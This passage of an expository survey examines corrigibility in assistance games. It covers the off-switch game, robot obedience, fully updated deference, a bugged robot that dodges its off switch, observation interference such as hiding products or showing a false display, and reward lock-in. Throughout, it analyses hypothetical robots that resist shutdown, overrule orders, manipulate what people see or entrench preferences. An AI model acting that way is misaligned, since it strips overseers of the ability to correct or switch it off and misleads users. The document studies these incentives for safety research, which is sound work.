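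Some decision theorists consider refusing free evidence a defect in the rival theories, and designers could avoid building robots that use them. Neth replies that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity and may want an assistant to share that attitude.

A more direct answer is that, under the rules of the game, the person's decision takes effect automatically when the robot waits, so the robot doesn't have to update its beliefs or choose again. If she is rational, waiting is at least as good as either alternative for every possible value of U. A robot that chooses on this basis will wait even if it is very cautious or doubts its own ability to update. The objection therefore applies only if the robot can hear her answer and then decide for itself. Neth notes that the two objections concern different versions of the game, one in which her answer is binding and one in which it isn't.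 Making her answer binding removes the problem of unwelcome evidence, but the robot may still refuse to wait because the answer could be misleading.

Neth concludes that attempts to prove that AI will be beneficial must either make strong assumptions about the agent, which may not hold for real systems, or make weak ones that apply widely but prove little. This is a reason against using the off-switch result as a guarantee. It doesn't undermine the calculation of when waiting is worthwhile, which Neth also uses to find the limit of 1.2%.

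*The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for a robot to preserve its off switch: well-calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational person and no other source of the same information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identified the last condition themselves. If the robot can find out elsewhere what the action is worth, it may have a reason to disable the switch, look for the answer and then decide. In the constructed example at 70% confidence, a robot that could discover for itself whether the action was good would earn 2.8, compared with 2.34 if it waited for a person who errs 10% of the time.

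## A stream of orders: what remains to learn once the robot knows a lot

In the off-switch game, the robot makes a single decision. Most machines take instructions repeatedly, and each instruction adds to what the robot knows about the person's wishes. Eventually the robot may know enough to recognise an order that goes against those wishes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether the robot should still obey.

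In this model, the person gives an order in every round. The robot sees the order and can then take any action, so it gives up nothing by observing the order. Each action has features, such as price or speed, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights, θ, never change, and only the person knows them. Rounds are independent, so an action affects only that round's reward.

Milli and colleagues track the robot's obedience, which is the probability that it does as she says, and its autonomy advantage:

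Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the action she ordered]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero.

### Doing better than the order

The best robot in this model updates its belief after each order and takes the action that is best for the mean of θ. Milli and colleagues prove that its advantage over an obedient robot is never negative. The best robot can always carry out the order, so it disobeys only when it expects another action to earn more.

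They also prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. A rational person's order rules out every θ under which a different action would be better. The action she ordered is best under every remaining θ, so the robot has no reason to do anything else.

Options A and B from the first example show how obedience changes when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the robot starts with no view about which option is right and now hears an order each round. If her errors are independent, the robot's best policy is to choose the option she has ordered more often, counting the latest order.

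| Round | Obedience, she errs 10% of the time | Advantage | Obedience, she errs 30% of the time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.07 | 79% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.09 | 75% | 0.14 |
| Long run | 90% | 0.10 | 70% | 0.30 |

The robot eventually ignores only the person's wrong orders, so its rate of obedience falls to the rate at which her orders are right. A less reliable person leaves more room for improvement, but the robot learns from her more slowly. By round 5, it has reached 91% of its final advantage with the careful person and 46% with the careless one. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features.

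### Estimating θ from a few orders

Averaging over every possible θ takes a lot of computation, so a designer may prefer a robot that acts on a single estimate. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the θ that makes her orders most probable, ignoring the robot's prior. The maximum a posteriori estimate (MAP) is the θ that is most probable given both her orders and the prior. Milli and colleagues prove that all methods that converge on the true θ eventually have the same advantage and obedience, but they can behave very differently early on.

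An MLE robot obeys her first order as long as some θ would make that order the best action. The proof has to cap the size of the weights, because after one order larger weights always fit better. The MLE robot also obeys the first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. Other methods don't guarantee this. For example, a Bayesian robot that is 95% sure that A is best will do A when she first orders B, while an MLE robot will do B. If the 95% was justified, obeying loses 0.05 in that round, but it protects her if the prior was wrong.

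The MLE robot is also less sensitive to a wrong assumption about how reliable she is. Suppose again that the Bayesian robot is 95% sure of A. If it assumes that she errs 10% of the time, it switches to B once her orders for B outnumber those for A by two. If it assumes 30%, it waits for a lead of four. The MLE robot switches at a lead of one in both cases. In the general proof, her orders depend only on the size of the weights relative to her noise level, so assuming the wrong noise level scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The proof assumes a noisily rational person, so it does not cover a person with a steady bias.

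### Orders that make no sense to the robot

A robot may also have the wrong list of features. Milli and colleagues give an example of three actions, each with two features, whose values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action is never the single best, because one of the outer two is always at least as good.

Suppose a robot can buy one of three loaves of bread, and its features are price and softness. The person orders the middle loaf every week because it is the only one without gluten. The robot has no feature for gluten, so no θ explains her order. The robot treats each order as a mistake and buys a different loaf, however often she repeats it.

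In the simulations, robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and some did worse than they would have by obeying every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but eventually reached the full advantage. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order, so Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many rather than too few.

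They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their experiment, and checks for each order whether an MLE robot that had heard only that order would have obeyed it. With the right features, the answer is nearly always yes. The bread robot would fail this check on every order for the middle loaf. If the check fails too often, the robot stops using its model and obeys every order from then on. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

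Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should choose methods that err towards obedience until robots have much better models of people. However, even a robot that passes the test obeys less as it receives more orders.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regards this decline as a fundamental flaw in any plan to keep machines correctable by making them uncertain. In these models, the robot defers because the person knows something that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can from her, it no longer has that reason to defer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument.

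A robot thinks that one of three goals is the right one, and that people know which. It pursues the first until it sees them going for the off switch, and infers that the right goal must be the second or the third. Suppose that the robot could achieve 100 by pursuing the right goal, 0 by pursuing a wrong one and 40 by a compromise, and that people would achieve 60 without it. (The numbers are constructed for illustration.)

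| What the robot does next | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carry on with the first goal | 0 |
| Compromise between the other two | 40 |
| Pick one of the other two | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 |
| Stay on, find out which goal is right, then pursue it | 100, minus the cost of finding out |

Without the last row, the robot would accept being switched off, even though people are less capable than it is. Adding that row makes it resist unless finding out would lower the reward by more than 40. It also resists before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn later.

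Arbital argues that giving the robot a doubt that no evidence can settle also fails. The robot leaves the choice to people only if it thinks their behaviour tracks the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If the doubt can't be resolved, the robot averages over the possible goals and acts as though the average were its goal, as the office-supply robot did after the human's only turn.

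Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, describe a similar case in an off-switch game with 100 rounds. Action a is worth −1 and action b is worth 1, but the robot doesn't know this. It proposes a, and the person tells it to switch off. In a game with one round, it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does nothing that round instead of switching off, then proposes b in the next, because b might earn as much as 99 in total. So having more to learn can also lead a robot to refuse to shut down, as having nothing left to learn may.

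Giving her a third answer, "wait", solves this version of the problem. If she can reject action a without ending the game, an order to switch off means that no other action is worth trying either, so the robot gains nothing by staying on.

Freedman and Gleave relax two further assumptions. Over many rounds the human must judge long plans, which makes mistakes more likely and gives the robot more reason to overrule her. Asking also takes her time, and a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless, so the best robot sometimes acts without asking. The failures in their examples are fairly mild, since the robot usually pauses or becomes more cautious and is unlikely to go ahead with the action she rejected. They suggest treating correctability as a matter of degree.

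### The reply that a well-informed robot need not defer

One reply is that a robot that has learned exactly what a person wants doesn't need correcting. If a person choosing between options A and B errs 10% of the time, a robot that knows the right option earns 0.1 more per round on average by overruling her mistakes than by always obeying her.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, whose group at Berkeley developed assistance games. Russell defends them by arguing that a robot could become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior ruled out everything else. A robot with a broad prior would stay cautious, ask permission and keep observing. If the prior excluded the true goal but allowed one that delivered 99.9% of the value, people would probably still be much better off than without the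 robot.

Yudkowsky answers that the robot can stop listening before it is certain, once further evidence is worth less than what it gives up to get it. He expects any learning rule that people can now write down to have settled far from human values by then. If someone found a perfect rule, the robot would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them change the rule.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell is right unless a robot can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct, in which case Yudkowsky is right. The bread robot shows how this might happen without an absurd prior. It is right about price and softness but still brings home bread she can't eat. Russell's 99.9% refers to the value of the outcome, and a robot can get nearly every feature right without achieving an outcome that good.

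### One wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests the reply with a robot whose reward formula contains a bug. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person tells the robot which action to take.

In nine games out of ten, the robot has the right formula. In the tenth, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she says. Knowing θ exactly wouldn't help, because the robot misunderstands how θ affects the reward. One game in twenty therefore ends with a loss of 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game yields more than 2, and even with the best possible orders the average reward is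 about −1.05.

Carey then adds an off switch that the person can use after the robot chooses the risky action but before any harm occurs, and tries several designs.

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can she get a positive average? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores it, since it expects 2 or 54 from carrying on | No |
| Separate code forces the robot to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
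| Separate code forces it to obey, but it can avoid the switch | Takes a route that avoids the switch | No |
| Shutting down earns the robot a large reward | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No, 0 |
| Shutting down earns as much as it expected from carrying on | Avoids the switch if doing so brings even a slight gain | Only if avoiding the switch has a cost |

The person gets 0.9 by always ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it takes the risky one. Working robots then earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0.

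The theorem that an inferring robot never does worse than an obedient one doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the robot's belief is correct. Carey concedes that the earlier results hold for a robot whose prior and reward function contain no errors. But people most need an off switch when other safeguards have failed, so they can't rely on one that works only if the rest of the system is free of errors.

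The test for missing features doesn't catch every error either. Suppose the person always orders a good action, but the robot can't tell it apart from a bad one and records both under the same name. During the initial period, the robot predicts her orders perfectly. It then takes over and performs the bad action every time, so if the good action is shutting down, it will never shut down again.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the two papers as opposite sides of a debate over whether this kind of disobedience is a feature or a bug. The A and B example suggests that the answer depends on how likely the robot's model is to be wrong. Suppose the robot is certain of A and overrules every order for B. Compared with obeying, it gains 0.1 per round if A is right and loses 0.9 if B is right. Overruling the human is therefore better on average only if the chance that the model is wrong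 is below 10%, which is the human's own error rate. In Carey's game, wrongly taking the risky action loses 51, while wrongly taking the safe one loses only 1. If the same losses applied to wrongly choosing A and wrongly choosing B, respectively, the limit would be about 0.2%.

The robot can't make this calculation, because its model puts the chance at zero. Designers have to make it instead, and they can't rely on the robot's confidence, since a robot with a bug may be as confident as one with a correct model. Gleave, commenting on the post with Freedman, gives the example of a robot that is certain someone loves vanilla ice cream and interprets a request for chocolate as a sign that the person won't admit to having plain tastes.

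Carey recommends combining a small shutdown module, which engineers can verify separately, with a robot that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It proves that, for a broad class of problems, no single reward function can meet all the usual requirements for an agent that people can correct and shut down. It instead gives the agent several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that safety comes before the task and deference no longer depends on how much the robot still has to learn.

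### Preferences that drift

All these arguments assume that θ is fixed. If a person changes her mind, a robot that assumes this also has a wrong model. In an example from *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), an assistant has stored herbal tea as Avery's favourite drink. When Avery asks for their favourite drink, the assistant brings tea, and Avery has to explain that the favourite is now coffee.

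The more evidence such a robot has, the longer it takes to correct. In a constructed example, a person who errs 10% of the time has ordered A 90 times and B 10 times when her preference changes to B. A's lead of 80 orders then shrinks by only 0.8 per round on average, so the robot overrules her orders for B for about 100 rounds.

Now suppose, in another constructed example, that the preferred option flips with probability 0.02 in each round and that the robot knows this. If it is right with probability c now, then one unobserved round later it is right with probability

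0.98c + 0.02(1 − c) = ½ + 0.96(c − ½)

A robot that starts out certain therefore has a confidence of ½ + ½(0.96)^k after k unobserved rounds.

| Unobserved rounds | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 90.8% |
| 6 | 89.1% |
| 20 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 56.5% |

After six rounds, the robot's confidence has fallen below 90%, so it is less reliable than a person who knows her current preference and errs 10% of the time. Seeing her choice first would now improve the robot's next decision, which wasn't true before. If preferences flipped a tenth as often, its confidence would take 56 rounds to fall this far.

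This robot never finishes learning, because old evidence goes out of date. Suppose that in each round either the robot or the person acts, and the robot sees her choice only when she acts. A robot that acts whenever it is at least 90% sure will leave about a quarter of the rounds to her, however long the game lasts, and the pair will earn about 0.93 per round. Raising the threshold to 94% increases this to about 0.94, because what the robot learns by watching her also helps in later rounds. If she made every choice, she would earn 0.90, and if the robot never watched her again, its average would fall towards 0.50.

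A robot that expects preferences to drift is also easier to correct. If it hears an order in every round and knows that preferences flip at this rate, two orders in a row that contradict its current belief are always enough to reverse that belief.

Drift in the human's preferences therefore removes one of Yudkowsky's premises, that the evidence runs out. But it doesn't make the robot accept being switched off, because the robot has a lasting reason to watch her choices and has to stay on to do so. The robot also has to know that preferences change and roughly how fast. The repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allows θ to change but doesn't model how, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes current alignment methods as still aiming at a fixed set of values or at the user's preferences as currently inferred.

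*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests whether an assistant handles drift by building changes of preference into the histories of simulated users. About 10% of users are left unchanged for comparison. After each change, at least three sessions have to involve the same area of life. Otherwise the assistant would never have to act on the new preference, and the test couldn't show whether it had noticed the change.

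*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preference drift from the assistive bandit, where the person's choices change because she is learning what she likes. In the bandit, θ stays fixed, and the robot can aim at it. If her preferences themselves change, someone has to decide which preferences the robot should serve. The example with flipping preferences assumes that only the current one counts.

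Even then, the robot has an incentive to stop her preference from flipping, because it earns about 0.94 per round while the flipping continues and could earn 1 without it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls this result "reward lock-in", and finds that common ways of training AI systems may reward them for locking in or otherwise influencing what users want.

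## Partial observation: when the person and the robot see different things

In most of the models so far, the person and the robot saw the same state of the world, and θ was the only thing the robot didn't know. If they see different things, the person's choice depends on what she believes as well as what she wants, and the robot has to infer both from the same evidence.

### One choice, two explanations

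Suppose a robot is trying to learn whether a woman prefers the train or the bus, and at first considers both equally likely. 90% of the time, she takes the option that looks better to her. Trains are running today, and the robot knows this. If she knows it too and takes the bus, the robot becomes 90% sure that she prefers the bus.

But suppose there is a 30% chance that she has read an old notice and believes no trains are running. Someone who prefers the train would then take the bus with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, and the robot's belief that she prefers the bus rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.34) ≈ 0.73. Watching her for longer hardly helps, because someone who prefers the train but still believes the notice behaves exactly like someone who prefers the bus. However often she takes the bus, the robot can never be more than 1 / 1.3 ≈ 77% sure that she prefers it. The robot would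 learn more by asking whether she knows that the trains are running than by watching her take the bus for a year.

In general, a robot that has seen oᴬ has to average over everything the person may have seen:

P(a | θ, oᴬ) = Σ P(o | oᴬ) · P(a | o, θ), summed over her possible observations o

This assumes that what she sees doesn't depend on θ. A robot that skips the averaging and assumes she sees what it sees will mistake her false beliefs for preferences.

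Partial observation also makes planning harder. An ordinary assistance game reduces to a problem for one imaginary coordinator because only θ is private. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the general case, in which each player receives private observations that depend on the state and on both players' actions. Each player then has to reason about what the other has seen, and the reduction no longer works unless the two can tell each other everything.

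### Deleting files

In the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, the robot has the same moves as in the original game (act, switch off or wait), but the person and the robot each have a private observation, and the action's value can depend on both observations. The person's preferences count as part of what she observes.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

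| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the robot always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she lets it run. The pair earns (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 on average.

The robot can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. The person can follow the same rule as before, and the pair earns (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, the most that any pair of strategies can earn. Unlike in the original game, an optimal robot acts without waiting for a rational person half the time.

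With legacy code, her decision would be wrong on both systems. She would stop it on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and approve it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. She isn't making a mistake, because she judges the code by an average that includes modern code. But a robot that took her refusal as a sign that the legacy code was harmful would conclude the opposite of the truth.

Her answer still reveals which system she has, which could be useful later. Suppose her system stays the same over many rounds, the robot never sees the payoffs, and she keeps to her rule. Waiting with legacy code loses 1.5 compared with running it. Knowing the system saves 0.25 in the next round, but the robot will learn it anyway the first time it waits with modern code, so the savings halve with each round and never add up to more than 0.5. The robot should therefore run legacy code without waiting and learn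 her system from the rounds with modern code, when it would wait anyway.

### When better information means less waiting

Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always wait without loss if it sees nothing useful that the person doesn't also know. If she sees nothing useful beyond what the robot knows, the robot never has to wait. Between these extremes, the robot does not always wait more as she learns more.

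In a second version of the file game, her system is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit, her best policy is to approve the code on 2.0 and stop it otherwise. The robot always waits, and they earn 1 on average. If she sees the full number, she can also approve the code on 1.1. The best plan is then for the robot to run type A without asking and to wait with type B, so that she can block the −5. They earn 1.33 on average, but the robot waits only half the time.

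Making the robot less informed can also make it wait less often. In another example, a robot offers to fix the bugs in a person's code. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it waits when there are few or some. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few. Garber and colleagues explain that new information lets the pair act in combinations of situations they couldn't single out before, and the best new combination may require more waiting or less. How often a robot defers is therefore a poor measure of how well informed the person is or how good the outcome is for her.

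### A few words can be worse for deference than none

If the robot in the file game could tell the person the code type, she would make the right decision every time. The robot could always wait, and the pair would earn 2. But letting the robot share only part of what it knows can make it wait less often than if it could share nothing. Garber and colleagues show this with a game in which the robot has three possible observations and the person has four, recast here as kinds of code and kinds of machine.

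| Her machine | Code 1 (25% of cases) | Code 2 (25%) | Code 3 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | −40 | −2 |
| Second | −40 | 20 | −2 |
| Third | −40 | −40 | 3 |
| Fourth | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The machines are equally likely. (The 3 in the table replaces a 2 in the original payoffs, with which always waiting would do just as well in the middle row below.)

| Different messages the robot can send | When the best robot waits | Average reward |
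|---|---|---|
| One (so it can convey nothing) | Always | 7.5 |
| Two | With codes 1 and 2 only | 9.9 |
| Three | Always | 10.4 |

With no useful messages, she approves the code only on the fourth machine, where every code is good. With two messages, the robot uses them to separate codes 1 and 2, because confusing these could lose 40. It runs code 3 without asking, in place of a third message, because that can lose at most 2. If it also waited for approval on code 3, that code would have to share a message with one of the others, and the average would be 9.75.

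With code 3 more common and the payoffs adjusted, one extra message can turn a robot that always waits into one that almost never does. In another example, the robot waits 20% of the time if the person can send it nothing but, surprisingly, 40% of the time if she can send it one bit.

If the person can tell the robot everything she has observed, including her preferences, the robot never needs to wait for her, because it can work out what she would have decided. Her full report can therefore replace her choice as evidence, but it also removes the robot's reason to let her decide. She would then keep the decision only if the robot had a separate commitment to defer to her.

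*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* provides such a commitment through a strict ranking of goals, and proves that the agent stays correctable in a single round of the partially observable game. The loss in reward depends on what the players can tell each other. In the original file game without messages, always waiting would lower the average reward from 1.75 to 1.

These results cover a single round with rational people whose feedback is free. Garber and colleagues ask whether such examples are common in practice. They also note that the payoff may not capture everything a person wants, so a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff may still be a concern.

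### A person who ignores what waiting means

In these games the person can learn from the robot's waiting. In the original file game, for example, waiting means that the code is modern. But people may not draw such inferences, so Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores what the waiting implies. They cite experiments suggesting that players who can't coordinate beforehand reason only one or two steps ahead.

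Giving this person better information can make the pair worse off. Suppose there are three equally likely situations. The action is worth 1 in the first and −4 in the third. In the second, it is worth 2 or −3, depending on something that only the robot sees. If she can tell all three apart, she refuses in the second because the action is worth −0.5 there on average, and the pair earns an average of 1/3. If she can't tell the first from the second, she approves in both, and the robot switches itself off whenever the −3 is possible. The pair then earns an average of 1/2, so a robot acting in her interest would keep her from distinguishing the first two situations if it could.

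### Hiding the wrong versions

Emmons and colleagues study this incentive directly. A robot's action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first by adding noise, without knowing the true state.

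In one of their examples, a person lists the available versions of CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. She can't see which versions are compatible with her other software. The robot can, but it can influence her only by removing versions from the list. Suppose five versions are available and two are compatible. If she picks at random from the full list, she has a 40% chance of success. If the robot removes the three incompatible versions, any version she picks will work.

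Each removal on its own is interference, because a shorter list contains less information about what is available. But if she knows that the robot removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can infer from the shorter list which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore distinguish interference by single actions from interference by the robot's whole policy. They prove that the best pair of strategies sometimes requires interference by single actions but never by the whole policy.

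The proof extends Good's theorem, that free evidence never harms a single decision-maker, to two players with the same goal. If the robot's policy in an optimal pair of policies withholds information, the robot can provide it instead. The person can disregard the extra information and choose exactly as before, so the pair gets the same expected reward. The argument assumes the person is willing to disregard information that would help with her immediate decision.

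### A false display as a question

A short-sighted person, who picks whatever is best for her now, won't do that. In the next example from Emmons and colleagues, she has to choose one of two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, one from Intel and one from AMD, and she slightly prefers one brand. She has a much stronger preference between machines built around graphics chips and ordinary ones. The robot knows neither preference and will later have to choose between a graphics machine and an ordinary one for her.

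Her choice now is worth 1 if she gets her preferred brand and 0 otherwise. The robot's later choice is worth 10 if it picks the right type and 0 otherwise. If all her possible preferences are equally likely, the totals are:

| What the robot does | Her choice now | Robot's choice later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows her the real machines | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Displays one of them as a graphics machine | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

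Her choice carries one bit whether the display is honest or false. With the honest display, that bit is about processor brands, which the robot doesn't need to know. With the false one, it is about her preferred type of machine, which affects what the robot does later.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, because losing the true information lowers the expected reward of her own decision from 1 to 0.5. The gain of 5 comes from the robot's later decision, which the theorem doesn't cover because it applies to a single decision-maker. With these payoffs, the false display is better overall whenever the later choice is worth more than 1.

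It also doesn't contradict the theorem about pairs. She could look at the real machines and use her choice as a code, picking the first if she likes graphics machines and the second if she doesn't. That would also earn 10.5, without any interference. But she and the robot would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to give up her preferred brand half the time, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

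They call this interference rather than deception because a person who knows the robot's policy can still hold accurate probabilities about the world, though she will be less certain. She may know that some displays are false and still pick the machine she likes, because others are genuine. But if she is sure that a display is false, she has no reason to prefer either label, and her choice doesn't reveal which type she wants. The robot can therefore use a display to ask about her preferences only while she thinks the display might be true.

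### When the incentive disappears

Emmons and colleagues identify several conditions that remove these incentives, which depend on why the robot interferes. The robot uses the version list to send the person a message, so it has no need to hide anything if it has no private information or can tell her everything it knows without losing reward. Then some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference, and she can trust what she sees.

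The robot uses the false display to get information from her, so letting it send her messages doesn't remove the need for the display. The incentive disappears if she plays optimally, as with the code above, or if both players can send messages freely. In the second case, she can state her preference and choose the computer she likes, so the robot has nothing left to find out.

Asking her directly would yield 11 in the example, minus a penalty for the burden of answering. Asking is therefore better than the false display if that penalty is less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues accept that asking is reasonable before a single decision, but frequent questions are a burden when the robot has many decisions to make. They add that real messages take effort and that the person and the robot may misunderstand each other, so they still expect interference to matter for assistants that can send text.

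### A person who makes mistakes

A noisily rational person creates another incentive, even when neither player has private information. In the next example, she chooses between two options for a computer command. One is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The robot can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which option is better. With the summary, the better option is worth 4 on average.

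With β at 1, she picks the better option 98% of the time after reading the summary, for an average of 3.93. After reading the manual, she is almost always right when 7 is at stake but right only 73% of the time when only 1 is, for an average of 3.86. She does better with the summary because she can't tell from it when the stakes are low, which is when she would be careless.

The advantage depends on how reliable she is. At β = 0.5, the manual yields 3.71 and the summary 3.52. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who is noisy enough never does worse with more information in a single decision. They call this counterintuitive, since one might expect the least reliable person to benefit most from a simpler choice. The result depends on the noisily rational model, in which her errors depend on the stakes, not on the length of the manual.

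### Five products

The experiment in the same paper combines private information with mistakes. Each of five products is worth the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for each product. The robot sees the second number for some of them, then hides a fixed number of products from her. She chooses among the rest according to the noisily rational formula, using only the numbers she sees.

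Hiding a product that the robot knows to be poor keeps her from choosing it, but also discards what she knows about it. The robot's best policy is to hide the products with the lowest second numbers, counting any number it can't see as 0.5.

Emmons and colleagues simulated 30,000 games for each setting, with β ranging from 0.01, where the person chooses almost at random, to 100. The table gives exact averages, calculated from the game's rules, for a person who always picks the highest number she can see and for one who picks at random.

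| Products hidden | Careful person, robot sees none | Careful person, robot sees two | Careful person, robot sees all five | Random person, robot sees two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 | 1.052 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 | 1.083 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 | 1.208 |

A robot with no private information should hide nothing, but one that privately sees two numbers should hide one product from a careful person, for a gain of only 0.019. If the person chooses at random, the robot should hide four products, leaving her only one. In the simulations, too, the robot hides more when it has more private information or the person is less reliable. But the experiment covers one game and one model of human error, and it didn't involve real people.

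### What her choice still shows

When the robot hides four products, it effectively makes the choice for the person. She still makes the final selection, and a log would record it as hers, but it carries no information about what she likes. A robot that remembers what it hid can allow for this, but another system trained on the log would count the four products she never saw as rejected.

Approval has the same weakness if the person sees only part of the result. Emmons and colleagues cite work by Lang and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward a system for hiding error messages, because people then rate its work more highly. The Berkeley thesis *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability* covers these failures along with observation interference and the off-switch results.

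In a similar case, an optimal assistant would instead show the person its failures. Suppose it installs some software, the installation works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, and not running it is worth 0. The installer's log is off by default. Without the log, she won't run the experiment, because running it is worth −0.5 on average. If the assistant turns the log on, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. The assistant gains from turning on the log because its reward depends on what happens, not on how its work looks to her.

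A robot that learns from a person's choices therefore needs to record what she could see, which options she had and whether it had changed either, as well as what she picked. Even then, the robot sometimes can't tell which explanation of her choice is right, as with the bus passenger and the old notice. In such cases it has to correct her information or ask her directly, though asking takes effort and her answer may be wrong. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they are interfering with what users see, and let users override the interference. This would also give the robot better evidence, because a choice she makes after restoring the full list shows more about what she wants than one from a list the robot has shortened.

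## Empowerment: keeping the person's choices effective without inferring a goal

When a robot hides four of five products, the person can still pick the fifth, but her choice no longer affects the outcome. In an assistance game, the robot avoids this only if its model implies that hiding the products would make her worse off. In another approach, the robot directly protects her influence over events, without inferring what she wants.

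### Counting what a person can bring about

Researchers measure this influence as empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about the state that follows:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

A is a sequence of actions starting in state s, S′ is the state where it ends, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. Because empowerment is the maximum over all p(a), it depends on what the person could do, not on what she is likely to do.

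Suppose a person has to leave a hall by one of four doors, each leading to a different room. Her choice determines which room she ends up in, so her empowerment is log₂4 = 2 bits. If a robot locks two of the doors, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. Noise would reduce it further, to 0.53 bits if each of the two remaining doors led to the other's room 10% of the time.

Information about θ measures what the robot can learn, while empowerment measures what the person can bring about. If she doesn't care which room she enters, she still has 2 bits of empowerment, but her choice reveals no preference. If the robot asks where she wants to go and then takes her to the same room whatever she says, it may learn 2 bits about θ, but she has zero empowerment over where she ends up.

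The two quantities are linked, however. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that her empowerment is an upper bound on how much an observer who sees only the sequence of states can learn about her goal. With two doors locked, such an observer learns at most 1 bit about which room she wanted. A robot that also sees her try a locked door can learn more.

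### Clearing a path

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add the person's empowerment to the robot's reward:

R = R_original + c · E_human

R_original covers matters unrelated to her goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of empowerment. In their first test, blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and only the robot could move them. The robot didn't know her goal, but estimated her empowerment by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. They compared this robot with one that inferred her goal from her moves. The table shows how often she reached her goal in 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

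| Robot's method | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal from every cell on the grid | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

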